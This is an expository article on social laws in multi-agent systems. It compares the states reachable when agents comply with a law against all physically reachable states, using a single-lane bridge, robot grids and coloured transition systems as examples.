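# Socially Permitted Reachability and Full Reachability in Multi-Agent Systems

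## Agents, states and social laws

A multi-agent system is a collection of agents, such as robots, vehicles or computer programs, that act in a shared environment where the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Designers usually give the agents rules, such as keeping to the right, waiting for the green light or putting shared tools back. If every agent follows the rules, certain situations never arise, but they may still be physically possible, and one agent that breaks a rule at the wrong moment can cause them. A system with rules therefore has two sets of reachable situations: those that can occur when the agents take any action available to them, and a usually smaller set that can occur when they all comply. A safety proof that covers only the smaller set does not show whether the system stays safe after an agent breaks a rule.

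The rules have been called social laws since the early 1990s, when Yoram Moses, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz began to study them as formal objects. The model of a system as a set of states with steps leading from one to another is older and comes from program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct.

### States, joint actions and reachability

A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, including the situation of every agent. A traffic light's state is its current colour, while a running program's state consists of the values of all its variables and its current place in the code. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, describe a transition system as basically a directed graph. The nodes are states, and an arrow from one node to another is a transition, a change that the system can make in one step. The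 system starts in one of the states marked as initial and moves from state to state along the arrows. Every possible step has an arrow, however unlikely the step is. Where several arrows leave a state, the graph does not show which one the system will take or how likely each is.

When a system has several agents, no single agent picks the next state. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman have all the agents choose their actions at the same time. If agents 1 to *k* choose actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ in state *q*, the list of these actions is the joint action (they call it a "move vector"), and the next state is δ(*q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ), where δ is the transition function. A state *q*′ is a successor of *q* if at least one joint action leads from *q* to *q*′. The actions available to an agent can differ from state to state, but each agent always has at least one, which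 may be to do nothing.

A path is a sequence of states in which each is a successor of the one before. A state is physically reachable if at least one path, however indirect or improbable, leads to it from an initial state. Initial states are themselves physically reachable, by a path with no steps. The full reachable set is the set of all physically reachable states.

Which states are reachable depends on which actions the agents have. In an example from Alur and colleagues, one program can switch a variable *x* from false to true, another can do the same for *y*, and neither can switch back. Both variables start false, and all four combinations of values are reachable. If the second program can switch *y* on only when *x* is already true, the combination with *y* true and *x* false becomes unreachable, although it is still a well-formed description of a state.

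A strategy is a rule that tells one agent what to do in each situation it can distinguish. Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial Social Systems*, require a strategy to pick the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart, so a robot that cannot see round a corner cannot adopt the strategy "enter if the corridor beyond is empty". Some models, such as that of Alur and colleagues, also let the choice depend on everything that has happened so far. A strategy fixes only one agent's choices, so it is usually compatible with many paths, depending on what the other agents do.

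### Two vehicles at a bridge

Two vehicles want to cross a bridge with a single lane. Each vehicle is waiting (W), on the bridge (B) or across (D, for done). A state lists vehicle 1 first, so (B,W) means that vehicle 1 is on the bridge while vehicle 2 waits. Each vehicle has three possible positions, so there are nine states. Both vehicles start at W, so (W,W) is the only initial state.

At each step, both vehicles act simultaneously. "Go" moves a vehicle from W to B or from B to D, and "stay" leaves it where it is. A vehicle at D can only stay. If both vehicles are on the bridge, in state (B,B), they have collided and can only stay from then on. Each vehicle sees where both of them are, but not what the other is about to do.

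The table gives the successor of every state under every joint action, with vehicle 1's action first. A dash marks a joint action that the vehicles cannot take in that state.

| State | stay, stay | go, stay | stay, go | go, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (W,W) | (W,W) | (B,W) | (W,B) | (B,B) |
| (B,W) | (B,W) | (D,W) | (B,B) | (D,B) |
| (W,B) | (W,B) | (B,B) | (W,D) | (B,D) |
| (D,W) | (D,W) | – | (D,B) | – |
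| (W,D) | (W,D) | (B,D) | – | – |
| (D,B) | (D,B) | – | (D,D) | – |
| (B,D) | (B,D) | (D,D) | – | – |
| (D,D) | (D,D) | – | – | – |
| (B,B) | (B,B) | – | – | – |

In (B,W), if both vehicles go, vehicle 1 leaves the bridge in the same step as vehicle 2 enters it, and they reach the safe state (D,B). The model includes only the states at the start and end of each step, so it does not rule out a collision between real vehicles during the step. A designer concerned about this would need a finer model, with more positions or shorter steps. The same row also shows how much each vehicle depends on the other. When vehicle 2 goes, it follows vehicle 1 safely if vehicle 1 also goes and crashes into it if vehicle 1 stays.

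To find the full reachable set, start from (W,W) and keep adding successors.

- After no steps the system is in (W,W).
- One step from (W,W) leads to (B,W) if vehicle 1 goes alone, to (W,B) if vehicle 2 goes alone, and to (B,B) if both go. That makes four states.
- From (B,W) the system can move on to (D,W) or (D,B), and from (W,B) to (W,D) or (B,D). That makes eight.
- From (D,B) or (B,D), the vehicle still on the bridge can go, and the system arrives at (D,D), the ninth.

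All nine states are physically reachable. The system can enter the collision state, (B,B), in one step from the start. It can also enter it from either of the two states where one vehicle is on the bridge and the other is waiting, if the waiting vehicle drives on while the other stays. The system can remain in any state for ever, because both vehicles can always choose to stay, but only (B,B) and (D,D) cannot be left.

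### Safety and liveness

A designer would want, at least, that the vehicles never collide and that both eventually cross the bridge. The first requirement is a safety property, which states that something will not happen, and the second is a liveness property, which states that something must happen. Lamport (1977) introduced these terms, which computer scientists still use, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. The paper is about programs made of several processes that run side by side, where events can occur in too many different orders to test them all. In one example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. One safety property is that the first process never puts a message into a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer.

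*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction between safety and liveness. It treats a property as the set of infinite state sequences that satisfy it. If a sequence violates a safety property, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and no continuation from there can undo it. For a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. No finite observation can therefore refute it, because the good thing might still happen. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer who has dealt with both kinds has covered every property.

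"No collision" is a safety property. "Both vehicles eventually get across" is a liveness property, even though a collision permanently prevents it, because the definition covers all sequences of states, including those this system could never produce. A wreck stays in place because of how this bridge works, while the requirement itself sets no deadline and prohibits no state.

Neither kind of requirement is enough alone. Two vehicles that stay at W for ever avoid a collision but never cross. Baier and Katoen note that an algorithm can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, so designers add requirements that force some progress.

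Safety in this broad sense can also restrict the order of events. In Baier and Katoen's example, a cash machine must not pay out before the customer has entered a correct PIN. The machine's state while paying out may be the same whether or not the PIN came first, so checking each state separately may not reveal a violation. A simpler kind of safety property, which they call an invariant, sets a condition that every reachable state must meet. A designer can often turn a property about order into an invariant by adding information to the state, in this case a record of whether a correct PIN has been entered. For an invariant, the system is safe exactly when no reachable state is bad. The bridge fails this test because (B,B) is in the full reachable set.

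### Why social laws

Moses and Tennenholtz start from settings where many agents get in each other's way. In one, fifty robots fetch and store goods in a warehouse and serve tens of customers at a time. A central controller could prevent collisions by deciding every robot's moves, but the communication, synchronisation and computation required grow steeply as robots and tasks multiply, and the whole system depends on the controller and its communication lines. At the other extreme, the robots could act independently and resolve conflicts as they occur. This works poorly when conflicts are expensive or hard to resolve, and collisions are usually both.

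Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, describe the same two extremes from the programmer's side. Their example is a project to fill a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. It would be unrealistic for one person to write all the programs, or to rewrite them whenever a robot joined or left. But robots with no common rules would either overload a central arbiter with requests or have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz accept both arbitration and negotiation, but want the robots to need them less often. Their remedy, which they credit to Moses and Tennenholtz, is the kind of convention that drivers already use. If every robot obeys a rule to travel along marked paths and keep to the right, the robots avoid head-on collisions without communicating.

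A social law, which some authors call a normative system, is a specification of which physically possible actions each agent may take in each state. Moses and Tennenholtz write Able*ᵢ*(*w*) for the set of actions that agent *i* is physically capable of in state *w*, and Legal*ᵢ*(*w*) for the set that the law allows. They place three conditions on the law:

- Legal*ᵢ*(*w*) contains only actions from Able*ᵢ*(*w*), since permission to do the impossible is idle.
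- Legal*ᵢ*(*w*) is never empty, so an agent always has some lawful action.
- Legal*ᵢ*(*w*) is the same in any two states that agent *i* cannot tell apart, so an agent always knows what it may do.

Doing nothing counts as an action here, and a law can prohibit it. A law made entirely of prohibitions can therefore impose a duty, such as putting out a fire.

A social law removes some of an agent's options but assures it that other agents will not take certain actions. Moses and Tennenholtz give the example of an intersection. If a waiting vehicle may pull out at any moment, no other vehicle has a plan that guarantees a safe crossing. Restricting the waiting vehicle gives another vehicle such a plan. Too many restrictions, however, leave agents with too few lawful actions to reach their goals. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for a balance the golden mean problem. They judge a law by whether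 it keeps the system within the states the designer finds acceptable and whether it leaves every agent able to attain its reasonable goals, which roughly correspond to safety and liveness, respectively.

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked through the trade-off for robots on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. They reject a law forbidding all motion, which would prevent collisions but keep every robot from going anywhere. Another law sends every robot round a single winding loop that covers the grid. Robots that cannot sense each other can follow it without colliding, and each reaches any goal in a number of steps proportional to *n*². But the law dictates every move, and a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach a nearby square. A more elaborate law uses one-way lanes and junctions where the first robot to arrive goes first. It assumes that robots can perceive others one square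 away and that there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. Under this law, a trip that would take *t* units of time on an empty grid can be made in *t* + 2*n*, plus a term that grows more slowly than *n*. A trip of length *n* therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid, but the robot can still plan its own tasks.

The guarantees in both papers hold for agents who obey the law. Moses and Tennenholtz explicitly assume that agents conform to every law the designer lays down, and they leave incentives to later work. Ågotnes (2011), in *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, a lecture on the logical theory that grew out of these papers, starts from the opposite assumption, that agents choose whether to comply. In the lecture, a law labels some transitions as illegal. Deleting the labelled transitions gives the graph of a system in which everyone complies, and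 the states still reachable from an initial state are the legally reachable ones. The illegal transitions remain possible in the actual system, so two vehicles at (W,W) that both go will still end up in (B,B), whatever law a designer writes for the bridge.

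## Defining the states reachable when everyone complies

When everyone complies, each agent *i* in state *q* chooses from Legal*ᵢ*(*q*) rather than from all of Able*ᵢ*(*q*). Moses and Tennenholtz place three conditions on a law: physical adequacy (every legal action is possible), non-triviality (some action is always legal) and epistemological adequacy (an agent always knows what it may do).

A joint action is lawful in *q* if each agent's part of it belongs to that agent's Legal set in *q*. A state is legally reachable if a sequence of lawful joint actions leads to it from an initial state. The set of legally reachable states can also be built in rounds. Let *L*₀ be the set of initial states, and let *L*ₙ₊₁ consist of *L*ₙ together with every state that a lawful joint action produces from a state in *L*ₙ. If the system has finitely many states, the rounds eventually stop adding new ones,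 and the set at that point contains exactly the legally reachable states.

A state is legally reachable if at least one path leads to it on which every agent complies at every step. A state with ten unlawful paths and one lawful path is therefore legally reachable. The designer may still find such a state unacceptable.

The law restricts only the agents. In Moses and Tennenholtz's model, the next state can also depend on outside inputs that no social law limits, such as a new order from a robot's owner. Social laws don't limit chance either. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a joint action leads to various next states with given probabilities. Applying the definition there means counting every next state whose probability is above zero.

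### Deleting the forbidden transitions

*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) represents the graph version of a law as a set η of forbidden arrows. If *R* is the set of all arrows, *R* \ η is the set of permitted arrows. *Conservative Social Laws*, a later paper by the same authors, uses rch(*s*, *R*) for the set of states reachable from *s* along the arrows in *R*. With *s*₀ as the initial state, the full reachable set is rch(*s*₀, *R*) and the legally reachable set is rch(*s*₀, *R* \ η).

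The counterpart of non-triviality is that deletion must not leave a state without a successor. The 2009 paper requires this for every state, whereas *Conservative Social Laws* requires it only for states that are still reachable after the deletion, so a law need not specify what to do in states that compliance rules out. This is convenient for a designer who trusts the agents, but if one of them breaks the law and the system enters such a state, the agents have no lawful way to continue.

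The two definitions also treat responsibility differently. Moses and Tennenholtz restrict each agent's own actions. In the 2009 paper, each arrow is labelled with the one agent that causes it, so a single agent is responsible for each forbidden arrow. Ågotnes and colleagues note that this leaves out simultaneous action, and they call the assumption a simplification that is not essential to the approach. At the bridge, both vehicles act at once, so an arrow usually depends on both.

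### Why compliance never adds a state

The legally reachable set is a subset of the full reachable set. If *q* is legally reachable, then some path leads to it from an initial state, with a lawful joint action at each step. By physical adequacy, each agent's part of each joint action is also in its Able set, so every joint action on the path is physically possible. Therefore *q* is physically reachable by the same path.

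A similar argument shows that adding prohibitions never enlarges the set. If Legal′*ᵢ*(*q*) ⊆ Legal*ᵢ*(*q*) for every agent and every state, then any joint action that is lawful under Legal′ is also lawful under Legal, so every path that complies with Legal′ also complies with Legal. On the graph, if η ⊆ η′, then *R* \ η′ ⊆ *R* \ η, and removing arrows cannot create a path. The subset result is the special case in which Legal forbids nothing.

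*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) gives an example in which three factories must each dump waste into a river on one day of a three-day cycle, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. Each factory has three choices, so there are 27 outcomes, three of which kill the fish. One law bans factory *a* from day 1, factory *b* from day 2 and factory *c* from day 3. Each factory then has two days left, so eight outcomes remain, and none of them kills the fish. A stricter law adds three more bans so that each factory has a single fixed day, which leaves one of those eight outcomes. Removing the ban on factory *c* from the first law raises the number of outcomes from eight to twelve, and one of the four new outcomes kills the fish.

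A new prohibition may also leave the set of states unchanged, because other lawful paths may still lead to every state.

### Law A at the bridge

Law A has two rules for the vehicles at the single-lane bridge:

- A waiting vehicle may not go while the other is on the bridge.
- When both vehicles are waiting, vehicle 2 must stay.

The table shows what each vehicle may do in each state and which states can follow if both comply.

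| State | Vehicle 1 may | Vehicle 2 may | Lawful successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (W,W) | stay, go | stay | (W,W), (B,W) |
| (B,W) | stay, go | stay | (B,W), (D,W) |
| (D,W) | stay | stay, go | (D,W), (D,B) |
| (D,B) | stay | stay, go | (D,B), (D,D) |
| (D,D) | stay | stay | (D,D) |
| (W,B) | stay | stay, go | (W,B), (W,D) |
| (W,D) | stay, go | stay | (W,D), (B,D) |
| (B,D) | stay, go | stay | (B,D), (D,D) |
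| (B,B) | stay | stay | (B,B) |

The law meets all three conditions. Each vehicle observes both positions, so it can always determine which row applies. Every action in the table is physically possible, and staying is always allowed. If vehicle 1 could observe only its own position, law A would fail the first condition, because it lets vehicle 1 go in (W,W) but not in (W,B).

From (W,W), lawful actions can lead to only one new state, (B,W). From there the system can move to (D,W), then (D,B), and finally (D,D). The legally reachable set therefore has five states: (W,W), (B,W), (D,W), (D,B) and (D,D). The other four states are physically but not legally reachable. One is the collision, (B,B). The other three, (W,B), (W,D) and (B,D), are harmless states in which vehicle 2 has gone ahead of vehicle 1.

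The full graph has 22 arrows, counting those that lead from a state back to itself, and law A deletes six. A state can remain reachable even when the law deletes an arrow leading to it. Without a law, the system can go from (B,W) straight to (D,B) if vehicle 2 enters the bridge just as vehicle 1 leaves it. Law A forbids this, but the system can still legally reach (D,B) through (D,W), one step later. The shortest way to get both vehicles across takes three steps without the law and four with it.

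Two of the six deleted arrows start at (W,B), where vehicle 1 may not drive onto the occupied bridge. No lawful path leads to (W,B), so a law without this prohibition would have the same five legally reachable states. The Kripke distance in *Conservative Social Laws* counts the arrows a law deletes, so it is six with the prohibition and four without it. The prohibition matters when vehicle 2 has broken the law by going first, because vehicle 1 can then prevent a crash by obeying it.

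No law that sets each vehicle's options separately in each state can exclude the collision and keep the three harmless states. The system enters (B,W) only when vehicle 1 goes alone from (W,W), and (W,B) only when vehicle 2 does. If both states are legally reachable, each vehicle may go in (W,W), so both may go at once and (B,B) is legally reachable too. A law that excludes the collision must therefore exclude (B,W) or (W,B). Excluding (W,B) also excludes (W,D) and (B,D), because every path to them passes through (W,B). Likewise, excluding (B,W) also excludes (D,W) and (D,B). So any such law can keep at most five states, and law A keeps five.

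A set of forbidden arrows may describe the behaviour a designer wants without being instructions that individual agents can follow. On the graph, deleting only the three arrows into (B,B) from other states would be an improvement, because the other eight states would stay reachable. But this would mean forbidding the joint action "both go" in (W,W) while allowing each vehicle to go. Neither vehicle sees what the other is about to do, so neither could tell whether going was lawful.

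The mirror image of law A, in which vehicle 1 must stay when both are waiting, also has five legally reachable states: (W,W), (W,B), (W,D), (B,D) and (D,D). The two sets share only the first and last states, so neither contains the other. The result about added prohibitions does not apply to such a pair, because each law forbids something that the other allows. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, describe a similar case, with a car at each end of a narrowed road. One norm requires the first car to move and the second to wait, and its replacement requires the opposite. They compare norms by the sets of paths that violate them and class this change as an "alteration", since it neither relaxes nor strengthens the norm.

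Which states are legally reachable also depends on how a law is treated when it forbids an agent every action in some state. Suppose that law A already forbids vehicle 2 to go in (W,W), and a designer adds a rule that forbids it to stay. Moses and Tennenholtz would not accept the result as a law, because it fails non-triviality. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, instead treat such a law as not applying to that agent in that state, so the agent may do anything it physically can. Vehicle 2 could then go in (W,W), and all nine states would be legally reachable, including the collision. Similarly, in *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026), an agent keeps all its actions in a state if an update would remove them all. Under rules like these, an additional prohibition can enlarge the set of legally reachable states, so a designer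 who uses them must check that the prohibitions together leave each agent at least one action in every state.

Moses and Tennenholtz also use legal reachability to describe what agents may take for granted. In their logic, an agent socially believes something if it knows that this is true provided the current state is legally reachable, and it does not know that the state is legally unreachable. Suppose that vehicle 1, once on the bridge, could no longer see whether vehicle 2 was waiting or already across. Under law A, it would socially believe that vehicle 2 was waiting, because (B,W) is legally reachable and (B,D) is not. The belief would be false if vehicle 2 had broken the law and crossed first.

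### Permitted steps and permitted strategies

So far, compliance has meant taking a lawful action at each step, but it could also mean following a lawful strategy. Moses and Tennenholtz call a strategy legal if the action it selects in every state is in the agent's Legal set. A state could then count as reachable under compliance if some combination of legal strategies, one for each agent, leads to it. These strategies produce only lawful steps, so the second definition can't give more states than the first. Whether it gives fewer depends on what the agents can see and remember, and on the form of the law.

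The two definitions agree when every agent sees the whole state and the law restricts each agent's actions state by state. To see why, let *q* be a legally reachable state and consider a shortest lawful path to it. This path never visits a state twice, because cutting out the loop would give a shorter lawful path. Each agent therefore has exactly one action on the path in each state before *q*. Its strategy can be to take that action in those states and any lawful action in every other state, where non-triviality ensures that one exists. If all the agents do this, the system follows the path to *q*.

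These strategies are memoryless, so each choice depends only on the current state. Reaching different states may require different strategies. At the bridge under law A, one pair of strategies can reach all five states because they lie on a single path. Without a law, no single pair could reach all nine, because a run that passes through (B,W) never passes through (W,B).

The definitions can come apart when an agent has no memory and cannot tell some states apart, since its strategy must then select the same action in all of them. Galimullin and colleagues call such a strategy uniform. Consider one agent, three states and two actions, *a* and *b*, both lawful everywhere:

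- In *s*₀, action *a* leads to *s*₁.
- In *s*₁, action *b* leads to *s*₂.
- Every other move leaves the state unchanged.
- The agent cannot tell *s*₀ from *s*₁.

The system starts in *s*₀. Under the step-by-step definition, *s*₂ is legally reachable by taking *a* and then *b*. But a memoryless uniform strategy must select the same action in *s*₀ and *s*₁. If it selects *a*, the system moves to *s*₁ and stays there. If it selects *b*, the system stays in *s*₀. So three states are legally reachable under the step-by-step definition, but only two under the strategy-based one.

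The difference disappears if the agent can count its steps, because it can then plan to take *a* first and *b* second. In general, agents that remember their past observations can follow any lawful path. They know how many steps they have taken, and epistemological adequacy ensures that their planned action is lawful in every state they cannot distinguish from the actual one. In this example, an agent without memory can also reach *s*₂ by tossing a fair coin at each step, which takes four steps on average. If *s*₂ is dangerous, a designer can dismiss it only by assuming that the agent has no memory and does not act at random. The step-by-step definition doesn't need this assumption, so it is the more cautious choice for a safety check.

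A law may also permit or forbid whole strategies. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000), each agent starts with a set of strategies, the law removes some, and the agent chooses among the rest. Suppose a robot turns left or right at a fork, then does the same at a second fork, and ends up in one of four rooms. The law permits two strategies, "always left" and "always right", but not switching between them. The robot can then reach the far left or far right room, but not the two rooms between them. Counting the start, the two second forks and the four rooms, there are seven states, and the permitted strategies visit five. If we check only whether each turn belongs to some permitted strategy, every turn passes, and all seven states appear legally reachable.

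In this case a state-by-state law could produce the same five states by forbidding a right turn on the left branch and a left turn on the right branch, because the robot's position shows which way it turned before. Suppose the robot instead passes two pillars in a corridor, each on the left or the right, and returns to the middle of the corridor in between. The two permitted strategies together visit every position, so both definitions give the same set of states. The definitions still differ on which sequences are lawful. Any state-by-state law that permits both strategies must allow the robot to go either way from the middle, so it also permits passing the first pillar on the left and the second on the right.

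Agents that are forbidden to switch can still make incompatible choices. Fernandez and colleagues place two robots at opposite corners of a grid of four squares, each aiming for the other's corner. A law that allows only clockwise moves, or only anticlockwise moves, gets both there safely. If a law let each robot choose a direction and keep to it, one might go clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and they would collide on the first move. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's laws remove strategies from each agent separately, so they cannot leave the direction open and also require the robots to choose the same one. The rule "not both go" at the bridge has the same problem.

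A guarantee can also assume more than obedience to the law. Fernandez and colleagues calculate how much reward each agent will collect, assuming that all agents obey the law and that each follows a plan that would be optimal if the others kept to a fixed default behaviour, such as doing nothing. An agent that obeys the law but plans badly may take the system to legally reachable states that this calculation does not cover.

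### Laws that depend on history

The pillar example requires a law that depends on what the robot did earlier. Moses and Tennenholtz allow for this in an extended version of their model, where plans can depend on an agent's whole history and the law restricts the plans. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, keep the step-by-step form and add a memory to the law. They call a law static if it always forbids the same actions in the same state, and dynamic if the actions it forbids in a state can change.

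A dynamic law has a set *Q* of normative states, which serve as its memory, and starts in one of them, *q*₀. One function specifies which joint actions the law forbids for each combination of system state and normative state. Another specifies how the normative state changes as the system moves. Huang and colleagues apply the law to pairs (*s*, *m*) of a system state and a normative state. The pair (*s*, *m*) leads to (*s*′, *m*′) if a joint action that the law allows in (*s*, *m*) takes the system from *s* to *s*′ and the second function updates *m* to *m*′. A static law is a dynamic law with only one normative state.

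Once the memory is part of the state, the earlier definition applies unchanged. A state *s* of the original system is legally reachable if lawful steps can reach the pair (*s*, *m*) for at least one memory value *m*. The legally reachable states are still a subset of the physically reachable ones, because removing the memory from every pair on a lawful path leaves a physically possible path. In the pillar example, the memory only needs to record which side of the first pillar the robot passed on.

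Some objectives require such a memory. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a producer makes one item at a time and two consumers keep asking for it. When both requests are pending, a static law can forbid serving the first consumer, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. If it forbids serving one, that consumer never gets anything. If it forbids neither, the producer may lawfully serve the same consumer forever. A dynamic law can ensure that every request is eventually met by giving the consumers priority in turn or keeping a queue.

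Memory also helps at the bridge. Suppose the law keeps the first rule of law A, that a waiting vehicle may not go while the other is on the bridge, but replaces the second with alternating turns. When both are waiting, vehicle 1 may go only at odd-numbered steps and vehicle 2 only at even-numbered steps. If vehicle 1 goes at the first step, the system enters (B,W). If vehicle 1 stays and vehicle 2 goes at the second step, the system enters (W,B). The two vehicles never have permission to leave (W,W) in the same step, so a collision is still not legally reachable. Pairing the nine states with the two possible turns gives 18 pairs, of which 16 are reachable under this law, all except the two with (B,B). All eight states without a collision are thus legally reachable, whereas a law without memory that excludes the collision can keep at most five of them.

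The drawback is that both vehicles must know whose turn it is. Epistemological adequacy requires that an agent be able to tell what it may do, so any part of the memory that affects its permissions must be visible to it or something it can work out. At the bridge, a shared clock or a traffic light would be enough. More complicated laws may need to refer to longer stretches of the past. Galimullin and Kuijer's own laws depend on the current state. They suggest a language that can describe past events for agents whose strategies use memory, but they expect that finding suitable laws would then be far harder.

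## Permitted states, permitted actions and lawful histories

A social law permits or forbids actions, so it is not obvious what people mean when they call a state "socially permitted". They could mean any of three things:

- The state is acceptable, which means that the designer is willing to see it occur.
- The agents entered the state by a permitted action.
- The state has a wholly lawful history, which makes it legally reachable.

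At the bridge, all nine states are physically reachable. Eight are acceptable, because the designer objects only to the collision. Five are legally reachable under law A, which keeps a waiting vehicle off an occupied bridge and gives vehicle 1 priority when both are waiting. The table compares the three meanings. Its third column lists, for each state, the other states from which a lawful step leads to it.

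| State | Acceptable | Lawful step from | Legally reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| (W,W) | yes | none (initial state) | yes |
| (B,W) | yes | (W,W) | yes |
| (D,W) | yes | (B,W) | yes |
| (D,B) | yes | (D,W) | yes |
| (D,D) | yes | (D,B), (B,D) | yes |
| (W,B) | yes | none | no |
| (W,D) | yes | (W,B) | no |
| (B,D) | yes | (W,D) | no |
| (B,B) | no | none | no |

The last step into (W,D) was lawful, because a vehicle on the bridge may always drive off it. But vehicle 2 must have broken the law earlier to get onto the bridge ahead of vehicle 1, so no lawful history ends in (W,D).

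Strictly, whether an entry is lawful is a property of the step, not of the state entered. The vehicles can enter (D,B) lawfully from (D,W) or unlawfully from (B,W), and their positions in (D,B) are the same either way. If remaining in a state counts as entering it again, the collision state also has a lawful entry, because two wrecked vehicles may lawfully stay where they are.

### Norms about states and norms about actions

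Most sets of rules contain norms on both actions and states. Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023) give examples from university life in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions*. Norms on actions, or "ought to do" norms, include the rules that teachers must not disclose a student's file and that nobody may smoke. Norms on states, or "ought to be" norms, include the rules that there must be no food in a laboratory and no more than four people in a lift. These leave open which acts will bring the required state about. Criminal law can also prohibit a state, such as being in possession of a drug, although people often describe it as concerned only with acts.

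Kulicki and colleagues use a building contract to show that a permitted action can lead to a forbidden state, and vice versa. A builder must finish some work by a deadline and follow safety standards. The work may be finished or unfinished at the deadline whether or not the builder acts safely, but acting unsafely may also cause an accident. The action norm forbids unsafe actions, while the state norms forbid accidents and missed deadlines. A builder who works safely but too slowly obeys the action norm and still ends up in a forbidden state, while one who throws things around the site but finishes on time without an accident breaches the action norm and ends up in a permitted state.

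Both mismatches can occur at the bridge. When vehicle 2 goes first, it breaks law A, but the resulting state, (W,B), is acceptable. The opposite can happen if the law consists only of law A's first rule, which forbids a waiting vehicle to go while the other is on the bridge. In (W,W) the bridge is empty, so both vehicles could lawfully go at once, and they would collide.

### Coloured transition systems

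Marek Sergot and Robert Craven represent both kinds of norm in one model by labelling states and transitions separately. In their coloured transition systems, green means permitted and red means not permitted. Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, imposes one condition on the colours, the green-green-green constraint, which requires a green transition from a green state to end in a green state. The other seven colour combinations of starting state, transition and final state are allowed. A red transition may end in a green state, as when vehicle 2 goes first at the bridge, and a green transition may end in a red state if it started in one.

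Equivalently, the constraint requires any transition from a green state to a red state to be red. Sergot uses this version to fill gaps in a designer's norms. In one example, a bank customer can deposit 10 euros, withdraw 10 or withdraw 20. Negative balances are red, and so are withdrawals when the balance is zero or less. These norms do not cover a customer who has 10 euros and withdraws 20. Sergot first colours the remaining balances green. The constraint then makes this withdrawal red, because it leads from a green balance to a red one. Finally, he colours the remaining transitions green.

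The order matters. If Sergot coloured the remaining transitions green first, the withdrawal would be green, and the constraint would force the balance of 10 euros to be red instead. A deposit leads from 0 to 10 and a withdrawal leads from 20 to 10, so those balances would have to be red too. Continuing in this way would make every balance red.

John-Jules Meyer's 1988 dynamic deontic logic has a stronger rule, that an action is forbidden exactly when it leads to a forbidden state. *A Dynamic Logic of Norm Change* (Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer, 2016) also defines forbidden actions this way. Kulicki and colleagues object that the rule gives absurd results once something has gone wrong. Suppose someone has an overdue debt of £20,000 and only £10,000 in cash. Paying back £10,000 would be forbidden, and so would giving flowers to a neighbour, because an overdue debt would remain in either case.

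Meyer's rule has a similar problem at the bridge. After a collision the vehicles can only stay, which keeps them in (B,B), so the rule would leave them without a lawful action. The law would then fail Moses and Tennenholtz's non-triviality condition. The green-green-green constraint avoids this because it applies only to transitions that start in green states. Kulicki and colleagues also describe an optional recovery rule that forbids agents in a red state from moving to another red state if they have a permitted way to reach a green one. They think this rule may not suit every case, particularly with several agents.

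An agent cannot always ensure that the constraint is met. At the building site, five transitions are possible from the start, two for safe work and three for unsafe work. Under the constraint, only the transition in which the builder works safely and finishes in time is green. But the builder chooses only how to work, and safe work may not be finished in time. A law that permits or forbids actions could meet the constraint only by forbidding both safe and unsafe work, which would leave the builder with no lawful action. In this model, therefore, no law on actions can guarantee an acceptable result.

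### From labels to lawful histories

Colours describe single states and single steps, whereas legal reachability depends on whole paths. Induction connects them. Suppose that two conditions hold:

1. Every initial state is acceptable.
2. Every permitted transition from an acceptable state ends in an acceptable state.

Then every legally reachable state is acceptable.

To prove this, let *L*ₙ again be the set of states that lawful paths of at most *n* steps can reach, so *L*₀ contains only the initial states. By condition 1, every state in *L*₀ is acceptable. Assume that every state in *L*ₙ is acceptable. Any state in *L*ₙ₊₁ that is not already in *L*ₙ results from a lawful step from a state in *L*ₙ, so it is acceptable by condition 2. By induction, every *L*ₙ contains only acceptable states, and so does their union, the legally reachable set.

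Law A meets both conditions. The initial state, (W,W), is acceptable. The only unacceptable state is (B,B), which the system can enter from (W,W), (B,W) or (W,B), and law A forbids the step in each case. All five legally reachable states are therefore acceptable.

A designer can check the two conditions without working out which states are reachable. Sergot does this for two trains that circle a double track in opposite directions and share a single-track tunnel. Each train can be west of the tunnel, in it or east of it, so there are nine states, one of which is a collision. Train *a* enters the tunnel from the west and may do so only when train *b* is also at the west end. Train *b* enters from the east and may do so only when *a* is at the east end. Sergot has a solver search for a lawful step from any other state to the collision state. It finds none, so trains that obey the law never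 collide unless they start in the collision state. This result concerns safety only. If *a* is waiting at the west end and *b* at the east end, neither may enter, so both must stay there forever if they obey the law. They can reach this state lawfully, for example if both are at the west end and *b* drives round to the east.

The two conditions together guarantee that every legally reachable state is acceptable, but condition 2 is not necessary. If we weaken law A by letting vehicle 1 go in (W,B), the legally reachable states are still the same five, and all are acceptable. But condition 2 now fails, because a permitted transition leads from the acceptable state (W,B) to the collision when vehicle 1 goes and vehicle 2 stays.

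To prove that the weakened law is safe for vehicles that comply, we can replace the set of acceptable states in the induction with a smaller set *I*. This set must include every initial state and no unacceptable states, and every lawful step from a state in *I* must end in *I*. The five legally reachable states form such a set. In general, a suitable set exists whenever every legally reachable state is acceptable, because the legally reachable states form one, but finding a simple description of one may be hard.

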